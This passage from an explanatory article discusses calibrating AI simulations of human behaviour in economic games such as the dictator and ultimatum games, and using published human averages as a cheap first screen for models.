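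Nobody has published human averages for most of these 60 games, so researchers have to collect them. The same applies to games with altered payoffs, such as SILICA's version of the ultimatum game.

Keeping new games secret also conflicts with publishing the data. Once the human results are public, future models may train on them. A reasonable compromise is to test the AI first, publish everything afterwards, and use new games in the next version of the baseline.

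### Can a small human sample correct the AI?

Instead of asking whether an AI is human enough to replace people, researchers can use a small human sample to correct its errors. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. One method combines three averages:

estimate = people's average − λ × (AI's prediction for those people − AI's prediction for a larger group)

Suppose 200 people give 28% on average in the dictator game. An AI predicts from their profiles that they will give 45%, and that 10,000 other people from the same population will give 47%. The AI overestimates how much the 200 give by 17 points, but if it is right that they are slightly less generous than the population, their average is too low. Giving the AI's correction full weight (λ = 1) produces an estimate of 28 − (45 − 47) = 30%. The 17-point error cancels out because it affects both predictions. In practice,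 researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ will be close to zero if the AI's predictions are useless.

Using the AI's answers without this correction can be risky even if the AI is usually right. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which an AI's labels were 90% accurate. When those labels were used in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, because the AI's errors were related to the variables under study.

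Calibration meets several of the nine requirements. It needs a defined population, individual-level data and the same questions for people and AI, but the AI doesn't have to behave like a human. But the gains have been small so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 AI predictions to 10,000 human decisions helped no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have. Calibration estimates what people do, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know how an AI will behave when it acts for a user.

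### Published averages as a first screen

Collecting new human data for every comparison would be slow, while published averages are free. Once researchers have turned an experiment into a test for AI, as in HumanStudy-Bench, testing another model with it costs little. The averages can therefore serve as a first screen if the criteria are loose.

For ultimatum offers, a screen could reject any model whose average offer is outside 29% to 52%, the range for most human experiments. This would remove four of SILICA's twelve models without recruiting any participants. A screen could also reject models that respond to a treatment in the wrong direction, when the direction of the human response is well established. Passing would show only that a model is worth testing properly.

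How much a researcher saves by removing models depends on the next test. A researcher who compares AI with people playing one another can reuse the same human sample for any number of models, so removing a few models saves little. But a researcher who wants to see how people treat each AI needs new participants for every model. If each model requires 300 people, removing four models means recruiting 1,200 fewer participants.

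A test based on typical human behaviour is unsuitable for judging whether an AI behaves well. In the dictator game, a test that rejected models for giving much more than the typical 28% would exclude one that always gives half, the split that people in Britain rated most appropriate.
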